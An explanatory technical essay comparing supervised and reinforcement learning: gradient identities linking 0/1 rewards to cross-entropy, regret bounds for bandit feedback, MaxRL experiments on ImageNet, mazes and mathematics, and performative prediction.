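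A model can still learn calibrated probabilities from single sampled answers if the reward takes the stated probability into account. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, notes that a 0/1 reward trains the answer and not the probability. It therefore subtracts from the reward the probability that the model gave to the sampled answer. A wrong answer then gets a lower reward if the model gave it a high probability, and a correct answer gets a higher reward if the model gave it a low one. On average, the resulting updates reduce the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, summed over the options. In the digit example, these updates stop at q = 0.7.

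*SanSi* compares this reward with an ordinary supervised loss in three training runs each. Accuracy was about the same, at 71.6–71.7% with the reward and 71.3–72.6% with the supervised loss. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was smaller with the reward in all three runs, for example 0.071 against 0.100 in the second. Three runs are too few to show that rewards give better-calibrated models in general, but the results fit the view that calibration depends on the quantity being scored, not on whether the model learns from sampled answers.

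### Turning one gradient into the other

Both versions adjust the same program, so one can compare the changes they make to it. Write p for the probability that the program gives to the correct answer y on some input, and π(a) for its probability of any answer a. The gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction in which small changes to the program's parameters raise that quantity fastest. Ordinary calculus gives

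∇log p = ∇p / p, or equivalently ∇p = p∇log p

Cross-entropy is −log p, so reducing it moves the parameters along ∇log p.

With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is p, so raising it moves the parameters along ∇p. REINFORCE estimates this gradient by sampling an answer a, and multiplying its reward R(a) by ∇log π(a). The average over all possible samples is

Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a)

Only the correct answer has a reward, so the sum has a single term, p∇log p. This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p.

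If the reward is divided by the probability p of the sampled answer, a correct answer earns 1/p and a wrong one still earns 0. The average gradient is then p × (1/p) × ∇log p = ∇log p, which is the cross-entropy gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives this identity for language models that learn from example answers. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes this kind of training as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward.

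A numerical example shows the identity at work. Suppose an image shows a 7, and the program gives probability 0.2 to "7", 0.5 to "1" and 0.3 to "9". Such programs usually compute a score for each answer and convert the scores into probabilities. As *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) sets out, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each score is the answer's probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct. Training moves against this gradient, so the average changes to the three scores are in these proportions:

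| Training signal | "7" (correct) | "1" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Reward of 1 if correct | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| Reward of 1/p if correct | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.30 |

The program answers "7" in one attempt out of five, and with a reward of 1/p it earns 5 for that answer. The scores then change by +4, −2.5 and −1.5. They don't change in the other four attempts, so the average change over all five equals the cross-entropy row.

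For a single input, maximising the 0/1 reward and minimising cross-entropy therefore push the model in the same direction, with strengths that differ by a factor of 1/p. Over many inputs, the combined directions can differ, because cross-entropy gives relatively more weight to inputs on which p is small. This affects how fast the model learns. Wu and colleagues consider the factor 1/p harmful when training on examples and cancel it, while *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for adding it to reinforcement learning. They agree on the algebra but disagree about which gradient trains better models.

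### Where the factor 1/p comes from

In supervised learning, the dataset supplies the correct answer every time, whereas in reinforcement learning the program has to produce it and succeeds in only a fraction p of its attempts. Weighting each success by the factor 1/p makes up for the correct answers missing from the other attempts.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore fits supervised learning into the policy gradient formula without any division, by treating the dataset as the source of the actions and giving every action an advantage of 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) starts instead from a popular reinforcement learning method and simplifies it until the reward is 1 or 0. It finds that the gradient then has the same form as in supervised learning, except that the model writes the answers it learns from.

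A plain 0/1 reward can also give the cross-entropy gradient. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a program can keep sampling answers to the same input until the correct one appears, and only then update. The update is ∇log p, with no weighting, where p is the probability of sampling the correct answer. This takes five attempts on average at p = 0.2 and a thousand at p = 0.001. Davis and Recht call this a new way to implement supervised learning, though not a very practical one, since the label was available from the start.

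| Source of the answers | Weight on an answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1 | ∇log p |
| Program, one attempt | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | p∇log p |
| Program, one attempt | 1/p if correct, otherwise 0 | ∇log p |
| Program, repeated until correct | 1 | ∇log p |

A program that earns 1/p for a correct answer has an expected reward of p × (1/p), which equals 1 for any p above zero. All policies that sometimes give the correct answer are therefore equally good by this measure. The 1/p identity works only because training calculates the reward from the program's current probabilities and then treats it as a constant during the update. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) makes this explicit for a family of such formulas, which reproduce the gradient of a loss but not necessarily the loss itself.

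No fixed reward for sampled answers could reproduce cross-entropy. If each answer has a fixed reward, the expected reward is a weighted average of those rewards and is therefore linear in p, whereas cross-entropy depends on the logarithm of p. So the 1/p identity doesn't show that minimising cross-entropy is the same problem as maximising some reward for correct answers. The forecasting version avoids this problem because its reward, the logarithm of the probability given to the label, is a fixed function of the action.

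The two objectives are still related. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* writes the logarithm as a series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The first term is the expected 0/1 reward minus 1, and the subtracted 1 has no effect on training. Maximising the expected reward is therefore a first-order approximation of minimising cross-entropy. The approximation is close when the program is usually right. At p = 0.9, log p is −0.105 and the first term is −0.1. At p = 0.01, log p is −4.61 but the first term is only −0.99. The kth term depends on (1 − p)^k, the probability that k attempts all fail, so the later terms matter most on inputs where success is rare.

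All the terms in the series are negative, so −log p is never smaller than 1 − p, the probability of a wrong answer. *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (2016) treats the logarithmic loss in standard classifier training as an upper bound on the error, which the designer wants to reduce but which is harder to minimise directly. The paper adjusts the bound so that it is exact at the start of training, when the classifier gives all classes the same probability. With two classes, the bound and the true error both start at 0.5. When the classifier is certain and correct, the error is 0 but the bound is still about 0.15. The paper's method recalculates the bound during training to keep it close to the error.

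### Does a conversion run the other way?

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich (2004) write that any supervised learning task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards. They add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to do this, because the new problem is harder. A reward contains less information than a label, as Schuurmans and Greenwald also noted. Barto and Dietterich also write that "in general, there is no way" to convert a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one.

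Their main example is a person looking for a place with good mobile phone reception. The signal meter shows how good reception is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk. In a supervised version, somebody would tell the person where reception is best in a number of example locations. Without such a teacher, the person has to move around and compare spots, because nobody can recognise the best spot by looking at it alone. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory, by contrast, can stop searching once they find it.

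The two kinds of learning also have different aims. A supervised learner tries to be accurate on average over a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas the person with the phone needs to find one good location, and accuracy elsewhere doesn't matter. Barto and Dietterich consider working around this by fitting a function to the rewards observed so far and choosing the action with the highest prediction. They object that this function needn't be accurate, as long as its maximum is in the right place. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.50 and 0.52. Predictions of 5 and 6 are far off but lead to the better action, while predictions of 0.51 and 0.50 are nearly correct but lead to the worse one.

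This objection shows that prediction is an indirect way to choose actions, but it can still work, because a sufficiently accurate function also has its maximum in the right place. Later theory supports this approach for tasks with a horizon of one step. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study environments in which complicated observations, such as camera images, come from a small number of hidden states. If each episode lasts one step, the learner can choose actions at random, record the rewards, and fit a regression, which is supervised learning with numbers as labels. Random choices try every action often enough that the only computational difficulty left is prediction, so reinforcement learning and regression are computationally equivalent in this setting. The learner still needs more data than one given the correct labels, because each trial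 tests only one action.

The equivalence fails at longer horizons. Golowich and colleagues construct environments that take longer to explore than the corresponding regression problem takes to solve, by any chosen polynomial factor. The proof relies on an unproven but plausible cryptographic assumption about how hard it is to recover a secret key from very noisy data. In a simplified version of their construction, the extra difficulty comes from the lack of labels. A supervised learner sees observations with labels that hint at the hidden state, while a reinforcement learner can only compare two noisy observations from the same episode. If a single observation is better than a coin toss by a small amount δ, the comparison is better only by an amount of the order of δ², so an advantage of 0.01 shrinks to roughly 0.0001.

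They also prove that, under a related cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for maximising reward works in all of the environments they construct, even if it can call a ready-made routine for the regression problem. The routine works on labelled data, but the learner has no efficient way to produce useful labels. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of hidden states, so comparing the results of different sequences reveals nothing.

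These are worst-case constructions, and Golowich and colleagues list two kinds of longer task that do reduce to regression: learning from existing data that covers the environment well, and acting in environments with deterministic transitions. For the general case, they make precise Barto and Dietterich's informal claim that a good predictor is necessary in these environments but not sufficient.

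### Partial conversions

Other researchers have nevertheless turned large parts of reinforcement learning into supervised learning. Their methods leave different parts of the problem unsolved.

Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, split a task of T steps into T classification problems, one for each step. The first classifier chooses the first action, assuming every later action will be optimal. The second chooses the second action, given what the first classifier does and again assuming optimal actions from then on, and so on. Their central result is that the reward the complete policy loses, compared with the best policy, exactly equals the sum of the T classifiers' losses. If each classifier in a ten-step task loses 0.1 on average, the policy loses 1. This equality holds in any environment, with any number of states,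 even if the agent can't fully observe the state.

The training examples are difficult to produce because whoever writes one has to know the best possible result of the remaining steps. In a three-step version of take-or-invest without discounting, the example for the first classifier is "take: 3, invest: 4", which depends on the best result of the two steps that follow. Each classifier's problem is myopic only because its rewards already include the value of the future, as in the shaping method that makes a myopic agent invest. Langford and Zadrozny say explicitly that they are not claiming "reinforcement learning is classification", because their result doesn't explain how to work out which past actions led to which later rewards. They suggest getting examples from a human expert or a simulator, though the expert's workload grows with the square of the number of steps.

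Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, a blog post from Berkeley's AI research group, propose a different division. They treat reinforcement learning as a search for two things at once, a good policy and good data. They start from the logarithm of the expected reward, and derive a lower bound on it that depends on both. Training then alternates between two steps:

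- Hold the data fixed and improve the policy. This step is exactly supervised learning, because it raises the probability of the actions in the data.
- Hold the policy fixed and improve the data. This step favours behaviour with high reward, but stays close to what the current policy would do.

A crude way to do reinforcement learning through supervised learning is to let the agent act with some added randomness, keep the 10% of its attempts that earned the most, and train the policy to imitate them. Eysenbach and colleagues write that it is easy to turn good data into a good policy but hard to find good data. If the agent never finds a good sequence of actions, it has nothing useful to imitate. The data also change whenever the policy does, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

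This view explains the original digit-reader construction rather well. With a 0/1 reward, the best data near the current policy are the program's own answers with the wrong ones removed. Imitating these gives the update ∇log p, the same as in Davis and Recht's repeated sampling. If there is only one correct answer, the filtered data are the labels. Supervised learning is then the case in which someone has found the good data before training begins.

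A third approach gives the policy the desired reward as an input. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, claims that this transforms reinforcement learning into a form of supervised learning. The agent learns from its past behaviour which actions went with which results, and every run is a correct example of how to get the reward it earned. In three-step take-or-invest, a run that invested at once and earned 4 becomes a training example whose input is state A, three steps left and a desired reward of 4, and whose label is "invest". A run that took every time earned 3, so its example has a desired reward of 3 and the label "take". *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that one uses the trained policy by asking for the maximum reward.

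*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents experiments with this method as an answer to Barto and Dietterich, whose "no way" it quotes. The agents learn to act using only supervised updates, even in tasks where the reward arrives late. But an agent still has to collect its own experience, and it can hardly learn to follow a command for a high reward if none of its experience comes close to one. Chance can also mislead the agent. Suppose it sometimes buys a lottery ticket and once wins 100. If buying a ticket is the only action in its records that led to 100, the agent will buy tickets when asked for 100, even if they lose money on average. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports a more basic failure, which is that repeated training doesn't converge in some environments with randomness.

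None of these methods contradicts Barto and Dietterich's reasons for their claim, because the supervised part of each needs examples that the environment doesn't provide. An expert, a simulator or the agent's own exploration has to supply them. Barto and Dietterich acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary between supervised and reinforcement learning, and that modern formulations can make it less clear.

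### A special case of the problem

After proposing his translation, Thomas asked whether, if the two set-ups are equal, every reinforcement learning technique becomes a supervised one when applied to a labelled dataset. Not every technique does, because supervised learning is a special case of reinforcement learning as a problem, not as a set of methods. Similarly, multiplying by ten is a special case of multiplication, but long multiplication doesn't turn into the shortcut of adding a zero to the end when one of the numbers is ten.

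REINFORCE, a general reinforcement learning method, can train the digit reader by having it guess digits and collect rewards. But this ignores the label's information about the digits it didn't guess, and that information makes the problem easier. Cross-entropy training depends on it, so it can't train the advertising system, where nobody knows which advertisement would have been correct.

Calling an image classifier a myopic reinforcement learner is therefore accurate about its task but misleading about its training. As in other myopic tasks, the discount factor is irrelevant and the classifier gets no reward for influencing later inputs. But a classifier that learns from labels generally doesn't have to explore or deal with the noise found in reinforcement learning updates.

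## What is lost when the correct answer is replaced by a right-or-wrong reward?

A classifier that learns from rewards instead of labels gets less information. It also learns slowly from inputs that it usually gets wrong, because the gradient of the expected reward is small there. No algorithm can recover information that the reward doesn't contain, but a designer can change the objective that makes the gradient small.

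### A thousand classes

Suppose an untrained program sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes and gives each class a probability of 0.001. The correct label provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the program instead guesses a class and learns only whether the guess was right, the reply is "wrong" 999 times out of 1,000. Because this reply is so predictable, it provides only about 0.011 bits on average, nearly 900 times less than the label.

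The gradients differ by a similar factor. If p is the pass rate, the probability that the program's sampled answer is correct, then the size of the average gradient for the correct class's score is 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under expected reward. Here those values are 0.999 and about 0.001. After one guess on each of a million photographs, a program that learns from rewards has found the correct class for about 1,000 of them, while with labels it would have had the correct class for all million.

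If the program remembers its mistakes and never repeats a wrong guess at the same photograph, the average number of attempts needed to guess correctly falls only from 1,000 to about 500.

| Pass rate p | Average attempts until the first success | Bits per right-or-wrong reply | Push under cross-entropy | Push under expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.081 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
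| 0.2 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both disadvantages are therefore worst at the start of training and shrink as the program improves. They also depend on the number of classes. With only two classes, the reward loses no information, because "wrong" identifies the other class.

### The price in mistakes

Learning theorists measure the lost information by counting the extra mistakes it causes. In the standard setting, a learner answers T questions in a row, each with K possible answers, and has N candidate policies to choose from. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best candidate.

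The role of K is easiest to see when one candidate is always right. The learner can then answer each question with the most popular answer among the candidates it has not yet ruled out. If a label shows that this answer was wrong, the learner can rule out at least half of those candidates, because those with the correct answer can't outnumber those with the most popular one. With a million candidates, it makes at most about 20 mistakes. If the learner is told only that its answer was wrong, it can rule out only the candidates that gave that answer, which may be as few as one in K. The number of mistakes can then reach about K log N, or 13,800 for N = 1,000,000 and K = 1,000. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, prove that the ratio between the two error rates is at most 8K log K in this setting, and that this limit is tight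 up to a logarithmic factor.

Usually no candidate is always right. The worst-case regret is then of the order of √(T log N) with labels and √(KT log N) with right-or-wrong feedback. Each term has an explanation:

- √T reflects chance. Over T questions, luck alone can make a policy look better or worse by roughly √T mistakes.
- log N reflects the number of candidates. With more of them, it is more likely that a poor one looks good by luck, but the effect is small. Squaring N only doubles log N.
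- K reflects the spread of the guesses. A learner that has to try all K answers gets evidence about any one of them in only about one round out of K.

With 1,000 possible answers, a million questions and a million candidates, these formulas give about 3,700 extra mistakes with labels (0.4% of the questions) and 118,000 without (12%), ignoring constant factors. To reach the same average regret per question, the learner without labels needs K times as many questions, which is a thousand times as many in this example.

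The best-known algorithm that achieves the √(KT log N) rate is too slow when there are very many candidates. In 2008, Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari introduced the Banditron, a faster method for linear classifiers. It adapts the perceptron, an early learning rule that responds to each mistake by raising the score of the correct class and lowering the score of the class it chose. The Banditron doesn't know the correct class after a mistake, so it guesses at random in a small fraction of the rounds. When a guess is right, it raises that class's score by the perceptron's usual amount divided by the probability of that guess. The average update is then the same as the perceptron's, for the same reason that a reward of 1/p gives the cross-entropy gradient. But if the Banditron explores in 10% of the rounds and there are 1,000 classes, a correct guess counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary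 perceptron update, so the updates are very noisy. Daniely and Halbertal later worked out the best achievable error rate for linear classifiers, which the 2008 paper had left open. It grows with K if one of the classifiers is always right, and with √K if not.

### When only one answer is right

The proofs that a factor of √K is unavoidable used questions with many correct answers. Most classification tasks have only one correct answer per input, so a correct guess reveals as much as a label because it rules out every other answer. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether this makes the factor smaller. They give the example of a person who sees an image with a program's answer and only confirms or rejects that answer, instead of choosing from more than 10,000 labels.

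They prove that the worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors, is the smaller of two quantities:

N + √T and √(KT log N)

The extra regret from learning with right-or-wrong rewards instead of labels therefore depends on the number of candidates, N. In the example with 1,000 answers and a million questions, a learner with 1,000 candidates has a regret of about 2,000, roughly the same as with labels. The older formula gives 83,000. Once N exceeds roughly √(KT), about 32,000 in this example, the advantage disappears and the learner has the full extra regret.

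Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers and can represent far more than 32,000 policies, so they fall in the range where learning from only a right-or-wrong reward is a large disadvantage. However, this is a worst-case result that Erez and colleagues prove with specially constructed tasks. Photographs of dogs resemble each other, so one lucky guess may improve the guesses for many other photographs, and the actual disadvantage can be much smaller.

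Regret also counts the mistakes that the learner makes during training, which don't matter to someone who only wants a good classifier at the end. For that goal, Erez and colleagues prove only that the learner needs at least about K/ε examples to come within ε of the best candidate's error rate. They leave open whether K/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough. If so, right-or-wrong feedback would add K/ε examples to the 1/ε² instead of multiplying it. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, both terms equal a million, so the feedback would only double the number of examples.

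### Giving rare successes more weight

The other disadvantage, the small gradient on inputs with a low pass rate, is easier to fix. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which uses the same right-or-wrong rewards but has a gradient close to that of cross-entropy if the model makes enough attempts at each input.

The method starts from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The series for log p that relates cross-entropy to expected reward has a kth term that depends on the probability that k attempts all fail. Taking the gradient of each term gives

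∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the sum. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1)∇p, so the kth term, after division by k, adds (1 − p)^(k−1)∇p. The first n terms add up to ∇p multiplied by (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p, which approaches the cross-entropy weight of 1/p as n grows.

A program can estimate the first n terms without calculating each one separately. The model makes n attempts at an input. REINFORCE sums ∇log π over the correct attempts and divides by n, while MaxRL divides the same sum by the number of correct attempts. If one of 1,000 attempts is correct, its weight is 1/1,000 under REINFORCE and 1 under MaxRL.

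This works because the update averages ∇log p whenever at least one attempt succeeds, as in Davis and Recht's repeated sampling, and is zero when every attempt fails. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the average update is (1 − (1 − p)^n)∇log p, which equals the sum of the first n terms. Extra attempts therefore do different things in the two methods. In REINFORCE they only reduce the noise in a fixed objective, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to cross-entropy. (The version used in practice subtracts an average over all attempts to reduce noise, and skips inputs without any success. This makes it equivalent to n − 1 terms.)

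GRPO, a policy-gradient method widely used to train language models, lies between the two. It subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a right-or-wrong reward. All four objectives then have a gradient of the form w(p)∇p, and differ only in the weight w(p):

| Pass rate p | Expected reward: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1−p)) | MaxRL, 16 attempts: (1−(1−p)^16)/p | MaxRL, 1,024 attempts: (1−(1−p)^1024)/p | Cross-entropy: 1/p |
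|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 641 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the 1,000-class example, multiplying these weights by p(1 − p) gives the gradient with respect to the correct class's score. This gradient is 0.001 for expected reward, 0.03 for GRPO, 0.64 for MaxRL with 1,024 attempts, and 0.999 for cross-entropy.

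GRPO's weight rises again when the pass rate is high, so an input that the model answers correctly 99% of the time gets as much weight as one that it answers correctly 1% of the time. MaxRL's weight doesn't rise again at high pass rates, but it can't exceed the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, inputs with pass rates of 0.01 and 0.001 get nearly the same weight, although cross-entropy would give the second input ten times the weight of the first. The GRPO column assumes enough attempts to measure the pass rate accurately. With only 16 attempts at p = 0.001, a success is rare among them, and GRPO's average weight falls from 31.6 to about 4.

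### Training an image classifier by guessing

Image classification is a useful test because the exact cross-entropy gradient can be computed for comparison. The MaxRL researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet photographs. The network started with random weights and a pass rate of about 0.1%. Every run made 20 passes over the data in batches of 256 images, with an initial learning rate (the size of the updates) of 0.1. Some runs used cross-entropy, while in the others the network guessed a class many times for each image and received a reward of 1 for each correct guess.

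REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with very many guesses per image. After 1,500 updates, its pass rate was still below 0.003 on every one of 1,000 sampled validation images. GRPO improved as the number of guesses increased, but stayed below cross-entropy. MaxRL came close to the accuracy of cross-entropy once it had at least 1,024 guesses per image. A milder weight proportional to 1/√p did better than REINFORCE and GRPO, but MaxRL had a higher pass@128 than this method with 1/128 as many guesses.

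MaxRL matched cross-entropy by using many guesses to recover the missing information. It made 1,024 guesses per image on each of 20 passes, or 20,480 in total, where supervised training needs a single label. Even with 1,024 guesses at an image, an untrained network has a 36% chance of never picking the correct class. Guessing this often is easy in the experiment because the network calculates the probabilities of all classes at once and the researchers already have the label to check each guess against, but an advertising system can't show one visitor 1,024 advertisements.

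The experiment may also make REINFORCE look worse than it is. At the start, every image has about the same pass rate, so dividing by p makes all the updates larger by about the same factor, much as a higher learning rate would. The researchers tried learning rates up to 1.0, ten times the standard value, but MaxRL's initial weight is several hundred times that of REINFORCE, so REINFORCE might have made some progress with much larger updates. The researchers caution that REINFORCE may have failed because the model was trained from scratch, since on a pretrained language model it produces usable gradients, though small ones on hard problems.

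### Mazes and mathematics

In the remaining experiments the exact cross-entropy gradient isn't available, so *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL only with other methods that learn from rewards.

The first of these tasks is to find a path through a maze on a 17 × 17 grid. A small language model with 3 million parameters writes out a list of moves and earns a reward if they lead to the goal. The model first learned from example solutions, so that it would sometimes succeed, and then trained on a million different mazes with 128 attempts per maze. The second task, GSM8K, is a collection of school mathematics problems. A model with 360 million parameters trained on the same problems up to 50 times, again with 128 attempts per problem. The table gives success rates in per cent on test problems:

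| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied answers | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO, which maximises pass@16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL more than doubles GRPO's average success rate in the mazes. On GSM8K its average is only four points higher, but the model trained with it solves a much larger share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. GRPO improves faster at first but peaks after about 10 passes over the problems, and MaxRL overtakes it at around 30. By then the model trained with GRPO nearly always solves some training problems and nearly always fails the rest. It stops learning from the ones it fails, because problems without a single success contribute nothing to training.

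Surprisingly, MaxRL beats PKPO even at pass@16, the quantity that PKPO maximises (60.3% against 53.6% on GSM8K). The researchers suggest that MaxRL makes better use of the available successes by combining all values of k, but they haven't tested this.

The largest runs trained two Qwen3 language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 updates, with 16 attempts per problem. On four sets of test problems, MaxRL's average success rate was similar to or higher than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. MaxRL reached GRPO's pass@k with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts. For the larger model, the range was 7.9 to 19.2, according to the project page for *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*.

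These savings require a perfect checker that picks out the correct attempt. Without one, a user can take the most common answer among many attempts, but the gains are smaller. With this method, the larger model solved 74.0% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 after MaxRL and 72.4% after GRPO. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, the difference was one problem.

The researchers also suggest that MaxRL gave the larger model abilities that the original lacked, but the evidence is weak. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the MaxRL version solved 27 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while the original model and the GRPO version each solved 23. On the three problems that only the MaxRL version solved, just 15 of its 12,288 attempts were correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about 12 correct answers in that many attempts.

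All these comparisons come from the MaxRL paper itself, which also lists several limits. The theory assumes rewards of exactly 0 or 1. A version for other non-negative rewards, which maximises the logarithm of the expected reward, beat GRPO in mazes where shorter paths earn more. The paper leaves the full theory of that version, broader tests of it, and tasks with several rounds of interaction to future work. Each model trained only on attempts it had just made, whereas many practical systems save time by reusing slightly older attempts.

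The formula also makes MaxRL sensitive to the checker's mistakes. Suppose the model can't solve a problem at all, but the checker wrongly accepts one answer in 1,000. When that answer is the only apparent success, MaxRL gives it a weight of 1, while REINFORCE gives it a thousandth of that. MaxRL inherits this weakness from cross-entropy, which is just as sensitive to a wrong label on an input where p is small.

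### How general is the loss?

The 1,000-class example is close to the worst case because the program starts with no knowledge. If supervised training first raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.2, the program needs an average of five attempts to succeed instead of 1,000. Labels are then used for the early stage of learning, for which rewards are least suited. Most reinforcement learning on language models starts after this stage, since the models have already learned from a great deal of text.

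In *SanSi*, some runs reached about the same accuracy with a reward as with a supervised loss, which fits this explanation. Those runs used a pretrained language model that chooses from a list of options, so even a random guess is fairly often right. The comparison doesn't show how well a reward would work with thousands of options or an untrained model.

Starting from a good model doesn't remove the whole problem, however. The maze model also began with supervised training, and GRPO still reached less than half of MaxRL's average success rate. A model with a respectable average pass rate can still fail almost every time on many inputs, and the choice of weight matters most on those inputs.

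Labels also have a disadvantage when a problem has more than one correct answer. Suppose a maze has two equally good routes and the training example shows the left one. A model that always takes the right-hand route solves the maze every time, but it gives the example a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy loss is infinite. Both routes earn the full right-or-wrong reward. MaxRL keeps the logarithm from cross-entropy but applies it to p, the total probability of all correct answers, so it doesn't tie the model to one solution.

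A mathematics dataset may contain the final answer to a problem but not the working. A language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probability of a correct answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it. This sum has far too many terms to compute, so the cross-entropy gradient for the final answer can't be calculated even though the label is known. A practical alternative is to sample some attempts and check their answers. The reward in such tasks doesn't replace a label that could have been used this way.

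People's judgements about which of two answers is better can train a language model directly, or they can train a reward model, a program that scores answers, which then provides rewards for reinforcement learning. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that using a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling answers from the language model can't add any. Yet it also reports that this two-stage procedure gives the strongest results in fine-tuning. So the amount of information in the training signal doesn't determine which method produces the better model.

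When nobody supplies the correct answers, the reward can come from another model. *SanSi* used its model as a judge to train a second model to generate answers, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. Labels were not available in this set-up, but the second model learns to give answers the judge accepts, and the judge is sometimes wrong.

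## What happens when a predictor's answers change the data it is scored on?

Supervised learning is one-step reinforcement learning only if the program's answers do not affect its inputs or labels. Classifying photographs of digits meets this condition, but many forecasts fail it once people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher rate then makes default more likely. Recommendations also change what people buy, and therefore the records the recommender learns from.

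A prediction can also make itself wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if enough drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route, that route becomes congested. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. By 1954, others had used fixed-point theorems to prove that a public forecast can influence an outcome and still be right.

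### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. They distinguish two standards for a model in this situation:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the deployed model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

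If deploying the model doesn't change the data, both standards give the ordinary supervised solution. Otherwise they can differ, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A feature x is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts an event's probability as 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the event. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

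If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the event has a probability of 0.6 at x = 1 when the forecast is uninformative (θ = 0). A model trained on these data learns θ = 0.1 and forecasts 0.6. Deploying it raises the true probability to 0.62, so the next round of training gives θ = 0.12, and later rounds give 0.124 and 0.1248. Retraining converges to θ = μ/(1−ε) = 0.125, where the forecast and the true probability are both 0.625.

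The optimal value is μ/(1−2ε), or about 0.167. The table shows the case x = 1, and the case x = −1 is its mirror image.

| θ | Forecast | True probability | Squared error of forecast | Variance of outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.0100 | 0.2400 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.0004 | 0.2356 | 0.2360 |
| 0.125 (stable) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
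| 0.167 (optimal) | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.2340 |

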